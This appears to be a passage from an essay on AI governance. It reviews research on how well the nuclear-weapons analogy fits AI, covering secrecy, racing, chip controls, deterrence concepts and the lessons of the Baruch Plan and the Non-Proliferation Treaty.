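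Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews evidence that such a lead would be hard to protect. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, found that Soviet spies had penetrated it despite its strict security. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving little time for work on safety. Stafford and colleagues model technology races and find that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

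Governments could save time by drafting terms before they need them. Early talks also help because a government that does not know whether it will lead has a reason to insure itself against falling behind. Terms that promised a larger share to whoever built the system first would weaken that incentive and reward racing.

### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has one use while AI has thousands, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. They add that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that governments do not agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

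According to Hatz, Baker gave a partial answer to the objection about detection in 2023, arguing that governments could reduce the problem to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and prepared inspection methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but acknowledge that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. They see no close nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, which others can then copy and run without repeating the training.

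All these objections concern how hard AI is to control. A more basic difference for a joint system is that a bomb has no objectives, so no nuclear treaty has had to specify any. The Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946 would have had wide discretion over a dangerous technology, but people would have exercised that discretion, and their governments could have argued with them.

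Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted into "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this arrangement, each power threatens to disable the others' AI systems to deter them from seeking dominance. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of atomic energy.

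Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals are unlikely to see an agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their relations stable. Zaidi and Dafoe caution, though, that the attempt to put atomic energy under international control is a single case.

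The lessons about governments carry over better than those about inspection, because governments would still do the bargaining. In 1946 neither superpower would be the first to take a step it could not reverse. Members of a joint AI project would face the same problem when deciding whether the leading country should hand over its models before the others closed their own programmes.
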